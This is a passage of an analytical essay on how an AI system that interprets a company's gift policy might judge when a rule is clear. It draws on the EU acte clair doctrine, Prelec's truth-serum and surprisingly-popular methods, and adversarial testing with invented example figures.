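A model's first interpretation can also create the agreement that later seems to confirm it, if people reuse it until they stop considering alternatives. Suppose 12 of 20 employees initially think that a spouse's ticket doesn't count toward the gift limit. If the model tells everyone for two years that it doesn't count, a new survey might find that 19 of 20 agree, even though the policy owner has never considered the question.

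Meaning arguably follows practice, so the reading really has become obvious. That is a fair argument on behalf of employees, and punishing one of them for relying on the practice would be hard to justify, but it is a poor reason for the system to stop asking. Since *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1977), the Court of Justice has explained the duty to refer partly as a way to prevent national case law that conflicts with EU law from becoming established. A company can guard against the same danger by surveying employees before it introduces the system and keeping their answers for comparison.

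Gur-Arieh and colleagues also point out that ambiguity can be useful. They cite evidence that removing some road markings can make drivers slow down and pay more attention to one another. A policy owner might similarly want employees to think about whether a supplier's hospitality is appropriate, which they are less likely to do if a system always answers yes or no. When the system refers such a question to her, she should be able to reply that the decision belongs to the employee's manager.

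### Scores without reasons

A clarity score seems to detect a property that the text already has. Petrić argues that EU law never treated clarity as such a property, and so never had an acte clair doctrine in the original sense. The doctrine came from France, where only the executive could interpret treaties. French courts got around this restriction by declaring a treaty clear and claiming to apply it without interpreting it. Advocate General Maurice Lagrange proposed the idea to the Court of Justice in the early years of European integration, but the Court did not adopt it.

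In *CILFIT*, Advocate General Francesco Capotorti rejected the acte clair doctrine because a judge can't know whether a provision is clear until she has interpreted it. Petrić thinks the Court's judgment followed Capotorti's view. On that view, a court concludes that a provision is clear through legal argument, and must give its grounds. Another Advocate General, Nils Wahl, had compared finding a true acte clair to encountering a unicorn. Petrić replies that courts create actes clairs rather than find them.

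Petrić's plea to abandon the term "acte clair" has had little success. The Court used it in *X and van Dijk*, and the CJEU's press release on *Remling*, *A national court or tribunal of last instance must always give reasons* (2026), still lists acte clair among the exceptions. Petrić's account of how courts decide that a rule is clear can be right whatever term they use. Dworkin similarly thought that "unclear" describes the result of interpreting a statute, and that readers call a statute unclear only if they think there are decent arguments for each of two competing readings.

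If clarity is the conclusion of an argument, an agreement score can't establish it, but it can be evidence that the argument is strong. When several interpreters separately work through the wording, context and purpose and reach the same reading, an error in the argument becomes less likely, much as a proof becomes more credible after other mathematicians check it. *Remling* allows for such evidence because it requires a court to explain why the matter would be equally obvious to other courts, but not to prove it in detail.

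Reasons also serve purposes that evidence of agreement can't. In *Remling*, the Court of Justice summarized the European Court of Human Rights' explanation that a reasoned decision protects people from arbitrariness, shows the parties that the court has heard them, and helps them understand the result. An employee who has to return two concert tickets can't learn why from an agreement score of 0.97. If the system writes that gifts offered together count as one, she can point out that the policy doesn't say so.

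Reasons expose assumptions to the policy owner too. In Case C, the system might write, "The rule covers suppliers, and this firm has not supplied anything yet." If the head of compliance audited the answer, she would notice the mistake immediately, whereas a confidence score would not show her where to look.

Grimmelmann and colleagues also raise a difficulty for this solution. People treat a judge's opinion as legitimate because it represents principled reasoning from legal sources to a conclusion. A model can generate a persuasive opinion without that reasoning, so a well-written opinion no longer guarantees that the reasoning took place. If a company only told its system to add a paragraph of reasons to every answer, the system could defend a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

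A reader can check some reasons without knowing how the writer arrived at them. "The watch is worth $900, and the limit is $100" is a good reason no matter who writes it. Checking works best for short arguments in which a reader can verify every step, and obvious readings usually have such arguments. If a system needs two pages of subtle reasoning to show that a gift rule is clear, the length of the explanation is a reason to ask the policy owner.

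### Asking interpreters to predict each other's answers

The "equally obvious" requirement concerns what one interpreter expects of others, so a measure closer to the test would ask about those expectations. Drazen Prelec, a behavioral scientist at MIT, proposed such a method in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person gives an answer and predicts how the whole group's answers will be distributed. The person then earns a score for the answer:

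score = log₂(share who gave the answer ÷ average share predicted for it)

People score well by giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, where the group's prediction is the geometric mean of individual predictions. The full score also rewards accurate predictions. Prelec proved that under certain assumptions, including a large group with shared background beliefs, honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest. The method needs no answer key, so a company can use it when its policy owner has never ruled on the question.

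*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) used the same two questions to look for the right answer. Its method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose share of the votes most exceeds its predicted share. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most people to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted. In tests that included state capitals and skin lesion diagnosis, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

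The bidder's dinner in Case C has the same structure. Suppose 70% of employees think the rule allows it, and they expect 90% of their colleagues to agree. The other 30%, long-serving buyers who know about the policy owner's rulings, say the rule forbids the dinner. They expect only 20% of their colleagues to agree, because they know most employees have never heard of those rulings. The table compares this with invented figures for the other two cases.

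| Case | Said "forbidden" | Average prediction for "forbidden" | Average share expected to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $900 watch | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| B: two concert tickets | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| C: bidder's dinner | 30% | 13% | 69% |

In Case C, "forbidden" scores 1.28 and "allowed" scores −0.31, so the method picks the minority's answer, which matches the policy owner's rulings. In Case B, each half of the group expects 90% to agree with it. These predictions average out to an even split, so neither answer is surprisingly popular. Case A is the only one where people both agree and expect to agree, as acte clair requires.

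A surprisingly popular answer isn't necessarily an obvious one. In Solan and colleagues' survey about a ski lodge's dynamite blast, 71% of judges said that the damage was not due to "earth movement". Based on the judges' estimates, the average prediction for that answer was at most 59%, even on the most generous assumption about the judges who disagreed. The method would therefore choose "no", but the question wasn't clear, since 29% of judges answered differently. To measure clarity, a company should look at the actual and expected levels of agreement and ignore which answer wins.

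The method can only reveal knowledge that somebody in the group has. If 10% of employees know how the policy owner treats bidders, a random survey of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one who knows. If only 2% know, the chance falls to 33%. If every model on a panel receives only the gift rule, none of them knows how the owner treats bidders, so their answers and predictions could match perfectly even if every answer was wrong.

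Predictions can also be biased, as the law students' predictions about courts were in Farnsworth and colleagues' study, so the company should check them against real answers whenever it has any.

### Searching for the strongest opposing argument

Voting and prediction both depend on someone thinking of the alternative reading, but a system can also search for it deliberately. After the panel has chosen a reading, the system asks another model or a person to make the best case for the opposite reading from the rule's wording, context and purpose. The panel members then read that argument and the best reply to it, and reconsider the question.

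Testing a reading against the best objection to it resembles what a top court has to do when it decides whether a competing reading is plausible enough. It also follows Dworkin's suggestion that a text is unclear when both sides have decent arguments. The system can then record the objection and why it fails.

For the $900 watch, the search may find only a doubt about resale value, which wouldn't change the answer. For the concert tickets, it should find the risk of split gifts, and for the dinner, the bidder's reason to buy goodwill. Either of the last two arguments would be enough to justify asking the policy owner, even if all nine models had agreed.

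A capable model can produce a plausible argument against anything. Grimmelmann and colleagues include adversarial testing among the ways AI-generated material might earn some legal weight, but the test is useful only if clear rules fail it less often than unclear ones. A company can check this by running the search on control cases. If the opposing argument persuades two of nine models that a $900 watch is acceptable, then persuading two of them about the concert tickets is weak evidence that the rule is unclear.

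The example of 100 questions shows what a good search could add. The panel was unanimous on 57 obvious questions and 16 others. Suppose the opposing argument changes at least two answers on six of the 57 and 13 of the 16, and the system refers all 19 questions. Of the 54 unanimous readings that remain, 51 are obvious, so the share of unanimous readings that are obvious rises from 78% to 94%. Six of the referrals are unnecessary. These rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own on questions that the policy owner has marked as settled or unsettled by the text.

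When a search finds no opposing argument, how reassuring that is depends on how good the searcher is. A model without information about the company's history or the rule's purpose may overlook the argument about bidders, as the panel did. Whoever runs the search should therefore have access to earlier rulings, drafts and employees' questions. Someone must also judge whether an opposing argument is plausible enough to matter, so the test still relies on the personal conviction that Bobek wanted to remove. But the argument is now in writing, so the head of compliance can read it during an audit and decide whether the system was right to reject it.
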